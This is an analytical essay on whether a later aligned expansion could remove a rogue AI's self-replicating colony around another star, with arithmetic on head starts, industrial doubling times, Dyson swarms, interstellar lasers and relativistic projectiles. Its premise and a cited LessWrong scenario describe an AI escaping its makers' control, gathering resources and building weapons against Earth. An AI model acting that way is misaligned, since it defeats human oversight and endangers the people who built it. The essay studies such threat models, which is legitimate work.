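# Could a later aligned expansion dislodge a rogue AI's colony around another star?

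## The question, the two sides and the physical limits

Interstellar conflict, meaning conflict between groups that hold different stars, is a small topic within the study of humanity's long-term future. No spacecraft has yet reached another star, so most of what anyone can write about it is physics and arithmetic. One open question is whether a civilization could remove a hostile artificial intelligence that had settled a star first.

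The standard case involves a Sun-like star 10 light-years away. (A light-year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometers. Tau Ceti, a real star somewhat smaller and dimmer than the Sun, is just under 12 light-years away.) An AI that has turned against the people who built it sends a probe there at half the speed of light. The probe arrives after 20 years and starts to build. The civilization the AI left behind still holds the Solar System. At some later date, now with AI that shares its aims, it launches a force at 0.9 times the speed of light. The trip takes 11.1 years.

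The years between the two arrivals are the head start, written H. If the force leaves L years after the probe, then

H = L + 11.1 − 20 = L − 8.9

| Force leaves (years after the probe) | Force arrives (years after the probe left) | Head start of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.1 | none: the force arrives 3.9 years ahead |
| 30 | 41.1 | 21.1 years |
| 100 | 111.1 | 91.1 years |
| 300 | 311.1 | 291.1 years |

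These figures are calculated from the distance and the speeds, not taken from a published study. The faster ship makes up less than nine years, so the launch date matters far more than the speed. The probe lands in year 20, and light from the landing takes another ten years to reach telescopes near the Sun, so the row for year 30 shows a launch made as soon as the landing is seen. A civilization that waits until then to act gives the colony a head start of at least 21 years.

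The case also arises only if the rogue AI lost the struggle for the Solar System or never tried to win it, because if it had won, nobody would be left to send the second force.

### The two sides

The rogue colony is an industrial base that an AI built around another star and runs against the interests of the civilization it came from. The aligned side is that civilization and the AIs that share its aims. This side arrives later and wants to remove or confine the colony.

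One probe can grow into an industrial base by building self-replicating industry, meaning mines, factories and power collectors that can make copies of themselves from local rock and sunlight. Such industry would grow by doubling until it ran short of material or energy, but no one has built it. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019), an article on a blog about interstellar flight, reports on a design study of AI probes by Andreas Hein and Stephen Baxter, who thought that useful self-replicating machines would need considerable computing power. Their most capable probe, the "Philosopher", designs what it needs as well as manufacturing it. The article also raises the worry that a probe able to improve itself might alter itself until it endangered its mission or its makers. A rogue colony could begin that way too, if a probe launched in good faith changed its aims during the voyage. The colony's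 origin makes little military difference, except that a civilization that launched the probe itself would know where it went.

### Four meanings of "dislodge"

Crippling the colony means destroying most of its industry. Eradicating it means removing every part that could regrow, including a dormant factory on a distant comet. Capturing it means taking control of its machines, or of the star's light and the planets' material, so that the aligned side can use them. Containing it means leaving it in place but keeping it from reaching other stars.

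The answer may well differ between crippling the colony and eradicating it. Suppose an attack destroys 99.9 percent of the colony's industry. Self-replicating industry grows a thousandfold in ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), so if it doubles once a year, the colony is back at its old size after a decade. If the colony is about ten light-years away, that is about when light from the attack reaches the Solar System. Crippling the colony therefore delays its growth, and the length of the delay depends on how soon the attacker can follow up.

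Capture is harder for the attacker than destruction, because the force has to stop at the star and leave something worth taking. If the colony sends out its own probes during its head start, even a complete victory at the first star comes too late to contain the rogue AI. But containment may succeed where eradication is hopeless. If stars are easy to hold, the advantage that protects the rogue AI's star also protects the stars that the aligned side settles first.

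### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of war call the relative ease of taking and holding territory the offense-defense balance. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used it to help explain why states that seek only to keep what they have still arm against one another. The offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and the defense has it when protecting and holding is easier than advancing. Jervis split the idea into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to strike or to wait.

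The cost ratio, written k, takes his question about money and turns it round: it is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each unit that the defender spends. If 20 cents of defense offset a dollar of attack, k is 5. A balance is defense-dominant when k is much more than one. Across light-years energy is a better unit than money, and the attacker's bill has to include the energy of the journey. Let D stand for what the colony has put into its defense and A for what the aligned side can put into the attack. The attack then succeeds, roughly, when

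A > kD

This formula is a simplification. Real fights involve thresholds and luck, and k will have one value for crippling a colony and another, presumably higher, for eradicating it. The formula is still useful because it separates how favorable the exchange is from how rich each side is, which the phrase "defense-dominant" tends to blur. Jervis wrote that aggression becomes next to impossible if the defense has enough of an advantage *and* the states are of roughly equal size. An aligned side with the industry of a whole solar system might outspend a young colony a thousand to one, and then a k of 50 would not save the colony. If the two sides are equally rich and equally committed, a k of 2 is enough for the colony to hold out.

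He also remarks that an army that can quickly put up effective defenses may be able to keep ground it took in an initial victory, which is why Britain and France found it so hard to push Germany out of France in the First World War. Although the Allies wanted to restore an earlier state of affairs, they had to do the attacking. The aligned side in the standard case would be in much the same position, except that the rogue colony would have taken empty ground and met no resistance.

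### Distance and energy

Light-lag is the delay in seeing or signaling across a distance, one year for each light-year. If the colony is ten light-years away, a telescope near the Sun shows it as it was ten years ago. A beam or message sent in response takes another ten years, so it arrives twenty years after the events the telescope showed. For a force traveling at 0.9 of light speed, the gap is a little over 21 years, unless it carries its own sensors and observes the colony again on the way.

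Speed is expensive, and at these speeds the familiar formula for kinetic energy, half the mass times the velocity squared, falls short. Relativity gives

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

A mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At half the speed of light, each kilogram carries 1.4 × 10^16 joules. At 0.9 of the speed of light, it carries 1.2 × 10^17 joules, about three times what ½mv² gives. That is equivalent to about 28 megatons of TNT, more than half the yield of the largest nuclear explosion in history, the Soviet test of 1961, so a mass moving this fast needs no warhead. Launching it takes at least as much energy as it carries, and a ship that is meant to stop must shed all of that energy.

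Accelerating one tonne to 0.9 of light speed takes about 1.2 × 10^20 joules. That is roughly two months of humanity's present energy use (some 2 × 10^13 watts), but only a third of a microsecond of the Sun's total output (3.8 × 10^26 watts). A fleet of a million tonnes would need a third of a second of that output if conversion were perfect, and more in practice.

Collecting that light takes a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its output. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the swarm as just "solar panels in orbit around the Sun" and adds that it need not encircle the Sun to be useful. A thousandth of a full swarm would yield about 19 billion times the power humanity uses now. The drawback for a colony under threat is that a swarm is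 large and bright, and orbits a star whose position anyone can predict.

The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilization uses the energy of a planet. Definitions of that amount vary, but a common choice is the sunlight that falls on Earth, about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. A Type II civilization uses the output of a star, and a Type III uses the output of a galaxy, which is around 10^37 watts for one like the Milky Way. Humanity is still well short of Type I.

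In the standard case, the colony has one Sun-like star and can become at most a Type II civilization on the Kardashev scale. The aligned side faces the same limit for as long as it has only the Sun. It can therefore have a large advantage in wealth only while the colony is young or after the aligned side has settled several other stars. Otherwise the two sides approach the equal size that Jervis made a condition.

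### What both sides can do

The analysis assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that there are no shortcuts such as wormholes, and that physics holds no surprise large enough to overturn the numbers above. Millidge (2025), in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, sets the same limits and remarks that "all bets are off" without them. The analysis also assumes that each side knows how to use the technology that physics allows, though it may not have built it yet. For example, a 20-year-old colony may have complete designs for a defensive laser system but lack the factories to make it.

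A technical lead in speed helps little, because neither side can exceed light speed. A force at 0.99 of light speed reaches the star in 10.1 years, one year sooner than at 0.9, but needs almost five times as much energy per kilogram. A lead in manufacturing matters more. A side whose industry doubles in half the time completes twice as many doublings in the same head start, and the gain compounds. Better sensors or more efficient lasers change k directly, in favor of whichever side has them.

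It is hard to guess which side would have better technology. The home civilization starts with far more industry and more computing power for research, but its discoveries can't reach the distant star faster than light. In the standard case, designs from home are at least ten years old by the time a force there can use them, though the force can also invent its own. The home civilization's research advantage may also run out. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, defines "technological maturity" as the stage at which a society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. If such a limit exists and both sides come close to it, they would differ only in wealth, position and preparation.

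### A small literature

Very little writing addresses this situation. Rob Wiblin, of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, called the literature on interstellar weapons "tiny" in a 2026 video. That video presents Millidge's essay, so the two are not independent evidence.

Most writing on AI and space deals only with the Solar System. A LessWrong post, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be …*, imagines defensive AIs that remain on Earth because the companies and states that control them have no mandate to leave. A rogue AI escapes into space, gathers resources there, and builds a laser with a beam wider than the Earth or steers a meteorite at it. The post concludes that where resources can bring decisive superiority, defenders must mobilize enough of them to beat any weapon someone could build from the rest. By that rule, an unclaimed star within reach is a danger. One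 commenter objected that huge, thin structures in space are fragile and that a cheap projectile from Earth might wreck the laser. The same objection applies to a rogue colony, whose collectors would be just as thin.

The most important claim about the stakes, from Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, is that if star systems are strongly defense-dominant, whoever holds them at the start could in principle hold them indefinitely. That passage of the paper does not show that star systems are strongly defense-dominant.

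Millidge comes closest to testing it, but he studies war between galaxies. He considers two mature Type III civilizations 2.5 million light-years apart, 250,000 times the distance in the standard case, and finds that the defender has a strong advantage. For neighboring solar systems, which he covers in only a paragraph, he expects offense and defense to be "much more finely balanced", with a small edge to the defender. Wiblin's video omits this qualification. Millidge also thinks that a young or inexperienced civilization would take far fewer resources to destroy than a mature and wary one. A colony with a 21-year head start is very young, and the defenses it could have built by then depend on how fast its industry has grown.

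## How strong the rogue colony is when the aligned force arrives

The colony's strength when the aligned force arrives depends on how long it has been alone and how quickly its industry doubles. The time alone can be calculated from the distance to the star and each side's launch date and speed. The doubling time is a guess because nobody has built the machines involved, and published estimates range from days to centuries.

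### How long the colony has to itself

Let d be the distance to the star in light-years, and let v₁ and v₂ be the speeds of the rogue probe and the aligned force as fractions of light speed. L is still the number of years between the two launches. The probe arrives d/v₁ years after it sets out, and the force arrives L + d/v₂ years after that same date. The difference is the head start:

H = L + d/v₂ − d/v₁

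In the standard case, a delay of L years gives the colony L − 8.9 years to itself, which is about 21 years for a 30-year delay and about 121 years for a 130-year delay.

Distance favors the faster side. At these speeds the force makes up 0.89 years for every light-year, so a 30-year delay would cost nothing if the star were 34 light-years away. That helps only a civilization that saw the probe leave and knows where it is going. If the aligned side first learns of the colony by seeing it land, L becomes the probe's travel time plus the d years that the light takes to come back. The probe's speed then cancels out:

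H = d + d/v₂

That is more than twice the distance in years, however slow the probe was, or about 72 years for the star at 34 light-years. Watching for launches helps most against a slow probe. At a tenth of light speed, a probe would take a century to reach a star ten light-years away, and a force could leave almost 89 years after it and still arrive first.

### Landing and the first factory

The colony starts from a seed. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) defines the seed mass as the smallest factory that can make all the parts and machines it needs for growth. In its design, astronauts run the factories on Mercury, Mars and the asteroids, so those factories are less independent than a rogue colony would have to be.

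A seed has to stop at its star, and stopping is expensive. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how a civilization could settle other galaxies, worked out how heavy a probe must be at launch to bring a 30-gram replicator to rest from half light speed. With an antimatter rocket the answer is 79 grams. With fusion it is 20 kilograms, and with fission 31 tonnes. If the same ratios hold for a seed of 1,000 tonnes, the fusion version weighs about 670,000 tonnes, and throwing it at half light speed takes some 15,000 years of humanity's present energy use. The 30-gram version takes about four hours of it. A rogue AI that has just lost the Solar System could hardly pay the first bill, though a magnetic sail, which brakes against the thin matter and fields of space, might reduce it. (Armstrong and Sandberg mention the sail and leave it out to keep their assumptions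 conservative.)

Assuming a 1,000-tonne seed therefore favors the colony. A lighter seed would take longer to grow, and one of 30 grams would have to double 25 times to reach 1,000 tonnes. The 30-gram replicator is also the least certain part of the scheme. Armstrong and Sandberg defend it by comparison with a one-gram acorn, which builds a large structure out of soil, air and sunlight. Their upper bound is the 500-tonne replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

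The seed then has to build its first complete factory. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a small probe around technology that exists or soon could. They estimated that it could replicate 70 percent of its own mass and would have to bring its microchips and other microelectronics from home. With 1,000 tonnes of imported parts, a colony that must import 30 percent of every machine stops growing at about 3,300 tonnes of machinery. If the imported share is one part in 10,000, it stops at ten million tonnes. To grow as large as a Dyson swarm, a colony has to make everything on site, including chips.

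For a period after landing, written s below, the colony hardly grows while it builds mines, refineries and a chip plant. No good estimate of s exists. Borgue and Hein also thought that the AI of 2020 could not run such a project without people, but the standard case assumes an AI that can.

### Growth by doubling

Once the factory can copy itself completely, its mass after t years is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^((t − s)/T)

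where M₀ is the seed mass and T the doubling time. The number of doublings between the seed and any later size M is log₂(M/M₀). Take a seed of 1,000 tonnes, or 10^6 kilograms, and a finished swarm of 10^20 kilograms. The swarm is 10^14 times heavier, which makes about 47 doublings. The table sets s to zero.

| Doubling time | Time to a full swarm | Colony after 21 years | Colony after 121 years |
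|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 years | full swarm for the last 9 years | full swarm |
| 1 year | 47 years | 2 billion tonnes | full swarm for the last 74 years |
| 5 years | about 235 years | 19,000 tonnes | 20 billion tonnes |

A force that arrives after 21 years could face any of these colonies. The 19,000-tonne colony weighs less than a fifth as much as a large aircraft carrier. If the two-billion-tonne colony turned all its mass into the kind of collectors Armstrong and Sandberg assume and placed them at Mercury's distance from a Sun-like star, it would have about 1.6 × 10^15 watts of power. That is 80 times what humanity uses now and about one part in 80 billion of what a full swarm would deliver.

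The aligned side would have to choose the size of its force without knowing which of the three cases it faced, because the light from the landing looks the same in all of them. A force that left at once would arrive 21 years later to find a colony with a mass between 19,000 tonnes and 10^20 kilograms.

The rogue colony's set-up time would help the aligned force less than one might hope. If set-up took five years, a colony that doubles every year would have 70 million tonnes instead of two billion when the force arrives. A colony that doubles every three months would still have finished its swarm four years before the force arrives.

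The target of 10^20 kilograms is also debatable. Spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance, it makes a film of 2.4 grams per square meter, much thinner than kitchen foil. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 3.92 kilograms per square meter, equal to half a millimeter of iron, which takes half the mass of Mercury. That is about 1,650 times more material but only 11 more doublings. A thousandfold error in the size of the seed or the swarm therefore moves the date by about ten doublings, while changing the doubling time from one year to five moves it by almost two centuries.

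### What sets the doubling time

The 1980 design by Freitas is the slow extreme. As Armstrong and Sandberg summarize it, the machine takes 500 years to copy itself, largely because it gathers fusion fuel slowly, and its other assumptions are also very conservative. At that pace, even a force that arrived 121 years after the seed would find it still building its first copy. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) starts from a similar 500 years and adds copying errors. Each generation loses 5 percent of its function, which slows the next copy, and assembly stops once function has fallen to 10 percent. By those numbers, a line of machines dies out after about 45 generations, just short of the 47 doublings that a swarm needs. The paper presents this as a toy model, and a colony could avoid passing on errors by building each machine from a checked master design and testing the parts.

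Economic statistics suggest much faster growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year with no further breakthroughs. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), labeled a rough research note, reaches a similar figure by a cruder method. American manufacturing uses physical capital worth about twice its annual output, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and Forethought supposes that capable AI managers would cut that to a year or less. Both estimates are based on an economy that already has every supplier it needs, but a colony has to create its suppliers first.

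Binder's method also gives a growth rate that fits a colony better than his headline figure does. His *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* compares today's economy with an all-electric one that runs on ordinary solar panels. Today's economy could grow at 1.15 a year, doubling in about seven months, but it burns oil and gas. The all-electric economy could grow at 0.48 a year, doubling in 1.4 years. A colony among asteroids has no oil fields, so the slower rate is the relevant one with present-day technology.

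He then asks how far better design could shorten this. The energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot double in less than about seven days. Binder designs a solar system for speed, using plastic film a fraction of a millimeter thick that is meant to last one year. Including storage, power lines, factories and supply delays, he gets doubling times between ten days and a month. The design is for Earth, where night and weather cut average sunlight at a good site to about 200 watts per square meter. In orbit at the same distance from the Sun, the panel on its own would produce the energy used to make it in a few hours.

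So energy is unlikely to hold a colony back. Binder suspects that robots, vehicles and chips, which need long supply chains, could be a tighter limit than power, though he says they are hard to reason about from first principles. Current robot production supports his suspicion. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that production now doubles about every three years on average, and that output cannot rise far above its trend until new factories open.

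Living things double their numbers faster than any of this. Fruit flies can do it in days and rats in about six weeks, and Forethought uses both to argue that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. These examples show that matter can copy itself that quickly in a warm environment full of food, but not whether machines that must also make chips and mirrors can do so on bare rock. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, considers such comparisons weak evidence on their own.

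The doubling time could also shorten as the colony grows. Based on the record of other industries, Forethought expects robot numbers to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings until it reaches 11 days, close to the bottom of Binder's range. The 47 doublings then take less than seven years. But the industries behind Forethought's estimate were still learning how to make their products. A colony that arrives with finished designs would have less to learn, and its early growth would depend on how soon it could build the complicated machines those designs require.

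### Taking a planet apart

The best-known estimate of how long a whole Dyson swarm takes to build comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury. It begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power throws material into space. Half the material is fit for collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put in orbit. The new collectors beam power back to the planet, which powers more launches. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

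The array grows several hundredfold in each five-year cycle, so it doubles much faster than once every five years. The first square kilometer of collectors delivers about 3 gigawatts, and a tenth of that power can lift some 33 kilograms a second off Mercury. Over five years this comes to more than five million tonnes, and half of it makes about 670 square kilometers of collectors. Growing from one square kilometer to a full sphere takes 55 doublings, so if the last collectors reach their orbits about 36 years in, each doubling takes roughly eight months on average.

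The plan limits growth by energy and the five-year lag, but not separately by the miners, refineries and launchers, which must also multiply several hundredfold in each cycle. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly achieve. They don't claim that anyone will do it on that schedule.

Heat is a more serious objection. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by thequantummilkman, points out that the Sun's whole output, if it all became heat on Mercury, would bring the surface to about 97,000 kelvin. The most heat-resistant material the post mentions melts near 4,000 kelvin, and a surface at that temperature can shed only about 10^21 watts. Even if the planet absorbed just one joule of heat for each joule spent lifting rock away, disassembly would take more than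 50 years at that temperature. At 2,000 kelvin, around the melting points of iron and many rocks, it would take about 850. Armstrong and Sandberg set aside nine-tenths of the power for refining and losses, which would add more heat wherever that work happens on the ground. The post is informal, but its central step is a textbook radiation law and the arithmetic is right.

The objection applies much more to planets than to swarms. Small bodies have more surface for their mass and weak gravity, so they shed heat easily and lifting material off them takes little energy. The post gives the mass of the asteroid belt as 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, and a thin swarm of 10^20 would use about 4 percent of that. A colony that can manage with lightweight collectors could leave the planets alone, at least if its star has a comparable belt. However, its machines would have to travel far to fetch material from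 scattered rocks in weak sunlight. *Prospects of SETI by small size optical telescopes* (2021) describes a similar limit for tiny probes that take their material from the gas of an interstellar cloud. The probes copy themselves in about two and a half years until they reach the edge of the cloud, where each new probe has to travel further for its material.

*Review and viability of a Dyson swarm* proposes a much more modest plan, in which more than 5.5 billion satellites around Mars would supply 18.35 terawatts, humanity's power consumption in 2019, within fifty years of the start of construction. This power is about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. A rogue colony that built this slowly would have no more power after half a century than humanity uses now.

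None of these works shows how to build a self-sufficient colony. Borgue and Hein come closest to ordinary engineering because they use real components, but their design is only 70 percent self-sufficient. The Mercury plan and Binder's solar film show that physics permits very fast growth if the necessary machines are available. Epoch AI says in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that almost nobody works out how hard such projects would be for AIs of a given ability, and it could name only one public example, Binder's. A doubling time of around a year currently has the most support, mainly because it assumes the least new technology. Three months is quite possible for a mature civilization, and five years would not be surprising for an isolated colony that must make its own chips.

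### How long the colony stays weak

For some years after the landing the colony is too small to resist a determined attack. If M* is the mass at which it can hold out, that period lasts

W = s + T × log₂(M*/M₀)

Suppose the aligned side lands a million tonnes of equipment, the colony puts a tenth of its mass into defense, and each tonne of defenses can hold off five tonnes of attacking equipment (k = 5). The colony can then hold once it has 200,000 tonnes of defenses, which requires a total mass of two million tonnes. Growing to that mass from the seed takes 11 doublings, which is under three years if the colony doubles every three months, 11 years if it doubles every year, and 55 years if it doubles every five years.

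Launching a force a thousand times larger, a billion tonnes, at 0.9 of light speed takes about five minutes of the Sun's total output, not counting the fuel needed to stop. The colony needs only ten more doublings to match it. With a one-year doubling time, the colony stays weak for 21 years, almost exactly the head start in the standard case. This period grows with the logarithm of the force's size and quality, but in direct proportion to the doubling time. The tonne-for-tonne exchange is a crude model of combat, and a projectile that never slows down would change it considerably.

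The aligned side can grow too, and this may be its biggest advantage. Humanity's present power use is 44 doublings short of the Sun's output. Suppose the home industry starts replicating on the day the probe leaves and doubles every T years, as fast as the colony will. It completes its own swarm after 44T years, while the colony starts 20 years later and finishes in year 20 + 47T. A force that sets out only when the home swarm is complete still arrives 8.9 + 3T years before the colony's swarm is complete. With a one-year doubling time, it arrives about 12 years early, when the colony has less than a thousandth of a swarm.

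The margin is thin, though. If the home industry takes 15 months to double and the colony 12, the margin shrinks to about a year, and a dozen years of hesitation at the start would use it up on its own. Unlike the colony, the home civilization has reasons to hold back. Having just survived a fight with an AI, it might be slow to hand its industry to self-replicating machines, and it would presumably want to keep Earth habitable.

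The colony's weak period ends abruptly. Ten doublings before completion, the swarm catches only a thousandth of the star's light, so a colony that doubles yearly goes from a thousandth to nearly everything within a decade. After that its power stays at the output of one star, and a force that arrives 200 years later meets about the same industry as one that arrives 20 years later. But the colony has had more time to prepare. In a year, a full swarm at one-third efficiency collects enough energy to pull apart a planet like Mercury some 2,000 times over, and the colony can use that energy to build shields, stockpile material and scatter its factories through the outer system.

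The colony can also use its power to launch probes, even before saturation. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission probes carries about 5 × 10^20 joules at half light speed. With their 50% efficient launcher, a saturated colony could send 130,000 of them every second. The two-billion-tonne colony, 21 years after landing, could send about one a week if it had built a launcher and put all its power into it. Even the 19,000-tonne colony, which would need some 2,000 years to launch a fission probe, could launch a 20-kilogram fusion probe in little more than a year. A colony may thus have launched probes to other stars while it is still weak enough to destroy.

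## Bombarding the colony from another star

A young colony may already be sending out probes, so the aligned side has good reason to strike early, and the earliest strike is one launched from its home star. A laser beam crosses the ten light-years of the standard case in ten years. A projectile at 0.9 of light speed takes 11.1 years, as long as a landing force, but it doesn't have to slow down to land. The fullest account of such weapons is Millidge's essay on war between galaxies.

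### The argument from war between galaxies

Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, and the first weapon he considers is the laser. Each star's Dyson swarm powers a phased array, which is many small lasers synchronized to act as one very large one. He estimates that a whole galaxy firing at one point could put 10^35 watts on a target a few hundred kilometers across. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10^32 joules, which he says the beam would deliver in 10 microseconds, though dividing the two figures gives about a millisecond. Wiblin repeats the mistake with "a few microseconds", but it doesn't affect the argument. The target would get no warning, because light from the firing would arrive no sooner than the beam.

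The beam is hard to aim because the attacker sees Andromeda as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. The paths of stars remain predictable over five million years, so anything tied to a star is an easy target. But a habitat that shifts its orbit at random could be almost anywhere, and a beam wide enough to cover all the places it might be would be spread so thin that it would only warm the habitat mildly.

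His second weapon is the relativistic projectile. It takes more energy than a beam, but it can carry sensors and small thrusters, so it can observe the target again as it approaches and steer until impact. A galaxy could launch trillions of them and have them break into smaller warheads near the end. However, they are slower than light, so a defender who sees the launch has up to 250,000 years to prepare. The defender only needs to push them slightly off course, because space is so empty that they will then hit nothing. A laser can do this by boiling material off a projectile's surface, and it can also blind the sensors. Sending light a short way takes far less energy than sending mass between galaxies, which accounts for much of the advantage he gives the defender.

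The attacker would therefore launch projectiles long before firing the lasers, so that everything arrives together, and keep firing without waiting to see the results. Invasion ships, which have to slow down, would come only after the bombardment had worn out the defenses. The defender would keep its industry moving and spread out, hold cold factories in reserve, lay dust across likely approaches and hide enough weapons to strike back. Wiblin follows this account closely but is more cautious about the lasers. Millidge treats synchronizing them across a galaxy as fairly straightforward, while Wiblin says nobody can be sure a civilization could do it.

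Between neighboring stars, the attacker's picture of its target is 20 years old instead of five million years old, and the defender gets at most about 13 months' warning of a projectile traveling at 0.9 times the speed of light. Both changes favor the attacker, but Millidge does not calculate by how much.

### How tightly a beam can focus

Every beam spreads, however good the optics. At a distance d, light of wavelength λ from an aperture of width a covers a spot with radius

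r = 1.22 λd/a

At an infrared wavelength of one micrometer, an aperture 1,000 kilometers wide makes a spot with a radius of 115 kilometers at ten light-years. *Search for Astrophysical Nanosecond Optical Transients with TAIGA-HiSCORE Array* (2021) gives a spot of about 50 million kilometers for a one-kilometer array of green lasers at 10,000 light-years. Scaled to the wavelength, aperture and distance above, that is 94 kilometers, which agrees with the 115 kilometers except for the factor of 1.22.

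By the same formula, a 300-kilometer spot in Andromeda needs an aperture of about 10^11 meters, or two-thirds of an astronomical unit (AU), the average distance between the Earth and the Sun. Millidge speaks of apertures "thousands of kilometers across", but one 5,000 kilometers wide would spread its light over a spot with a radius of nearly six million kilometers. His own essay implies that this is too small. It puts the telescope needed to pick out one kilometer in Andromeda at about 100 AU, and optics that can resolve a patch of a given size can also focus on one. By that figure, a 300-kilometer spot needs a third of an AU.

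An anonymous web critique, Space-Warfare-Analysis' *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, identifies this error but overestimates the array size needed. An array 10^14 to 10^15 meters wide, as it proposes, would focus the beam to a few hundred meters or less. *The Search for Directed Intelligence* (Lubin 2016), a study of how far away people could detect alien lasers, associates an array 10^11 meters wide with a civilization that uses a whole star's energy. So the intergalactic laser is a project on the scale of a Dyson swarm.

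The difficulty mostly goes away at ten light-years. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), a long blog analysis by sgeos, likewise concludes that beams are practical between stars but useless between galaxies.

Power matters as much as focus. Lubin's arrays run on the sunlight that falls on them at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and he assumes they convert half of it into laser light. An array ten times wider therefore has a hundred times the power and a spot with a hundredth of the area, so the light on the target is 10,000 times as intense. The table applies his assumptions to the standard case.

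| Width of the array | Beam power | Spot radius at ten light-years | Intensity on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 70 billion watts | 11,500 km | 0.0002 watts per square meter |
| 1,000 km | 7 × 10^14 watts | 115 km | 17,000 watts per square meter |
| 10,000 km | 7 × 10^16 watts | 11.5 km | 170 million watts per square meter |

Lubin thinks humanity could build the smallest of these this century, but it would do nothing to a colony. The middle one would light its target about 12 times as brightly as the Sun lights the Earth, enough to heat a thin sheet to about 620 kelvin and ruin plastic or electronics. The largest could boil away half a millimeter of iron in a fifth of a second. Its area would be less than a billionth of the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance.

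*Beam propagation simulation of phased laser arrays with atmospheric perturbations* (2021) simulated ground-based arrays like these firing up through the air and found that they could keep a beam sharply focused in space under good conditions. It lists powering lunar bases, pushing spacecraft and boiling the surface of incoming asteroids among their uses. A colony would do something very similar to an incoming projectile, so attacker and defender could use the same kind of array.

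### Firing at a 20-year-old picture

A 115-kilometer spot ten light-years away covers the same angle as half a millimeter on the Moon seen from Earth. *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (2025) notes that even with much wider beams, a sender would need precise pointing and detailed knowledge of how the stars move. Aiming this precisely seems manageable when the target is a natural body. To hit an Earth-sized planet after 20 years, the attacker has to know its velocity to about one centimeter per second, which two good measurements of its position taken years apart would provide.

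An object with an engine is much harder to hit. Suppose a factory changes its velocity by 100 meters per second just after emitting the light the attacker will use to aim. Ignoring orbital motion, it will be 63 million kilometers, or 0.4 AU, from its expected position when the beam arrives. The maneuver takes 5,000 joules per kilogram before engine losses, or 5 × 10^12 joules for a million-tonne factory. The two-billion-tonne colony described earlier collects that much energy in three milliseconds.

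Orbits help the attacker somewhat. In 20 years, one push along an orbit like the Earth's moves an object about three times as far along its track as the same push would in free space, but the object stays within roughly two million kilometers of its old path. The attacker therefore has to search a ring instead of a large part of the system. Repeated pushes in different directions widen the ring.

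An attacker with enough power could burn the whole area around the star instead of aiming at individual targets. If all the energy landed, burning through half a millimeter of iron across a disc reaching out to 30 AU, about Neptune's distance from the Sun, would take about two months of the Sun's entire output. A meter of rock would take about 160 years of that output, and the targets would keep moving during that time. Beams therefore threaten thin objects wherever they are, but threaten thick ones only if they follow a predictable path.

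The star, its planets and its large moons and asteroids all move predictably. So does a Dyson swarm as a whole, though its individual collectors may not. At Mercury's distance, starlight pushes on a film of 2.4 grams per square meter with about a third of the force of the star's gravity, so a collector this light could change its velocity by 100 meters per second in a couple of hours just by tilting. This maneuvering does not protect a complete swarm, because a beam that misses one collector hits another.

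When aiming at a young colony, an attacker has more trouble with its growth than with its dodging. From 10 light-years away, a beam arrives 20 years after the moment shown in the image used to aim it. If the colony doubles every year, it will be a million times larger by then, and most of the targets will not be in the image. An attacker who sees the landing can fire at the body where the probe came down and at the orbits where collectors would probably go, but the beam will arrive at least 20 years after the landing. By then the colony may have moved most of its industry elsewhere.

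### What the flight does to a projectile

A projectile can check its target's position in flight and correct its course. A ten-tonne iron rod, ten meters long and 40 centimeters thick, would carry 1.2 × 10^21 joules at 0.9 of light speed. That is nearly two years of humanity's present energy use, and roughly the energy needed to pull apart an asteroid 100 kilometers across against its own gravity. If the rod's sensors find that the target has moved by 0.4 AU when the rod is still one light-year away, it needs only about 1.8 kilometers per second of sideways speed to correct, which an ordinary rocket could provide.

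A projectile first has to survive the thin gas and dust between the stars. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, studied a gram-scale craft flying to Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light-years away, at a fifth of light speed. They found that dust would strip about half a millimeter from its front surface, or up to three times that if the route has as much gas and dust as measurements allow. A single grain larger than 15 micrometers would destroy the craft, but in their standard model such grains are rare enough to ignore. They recommend a needle-shaped craft with a few millimeters of shielding.

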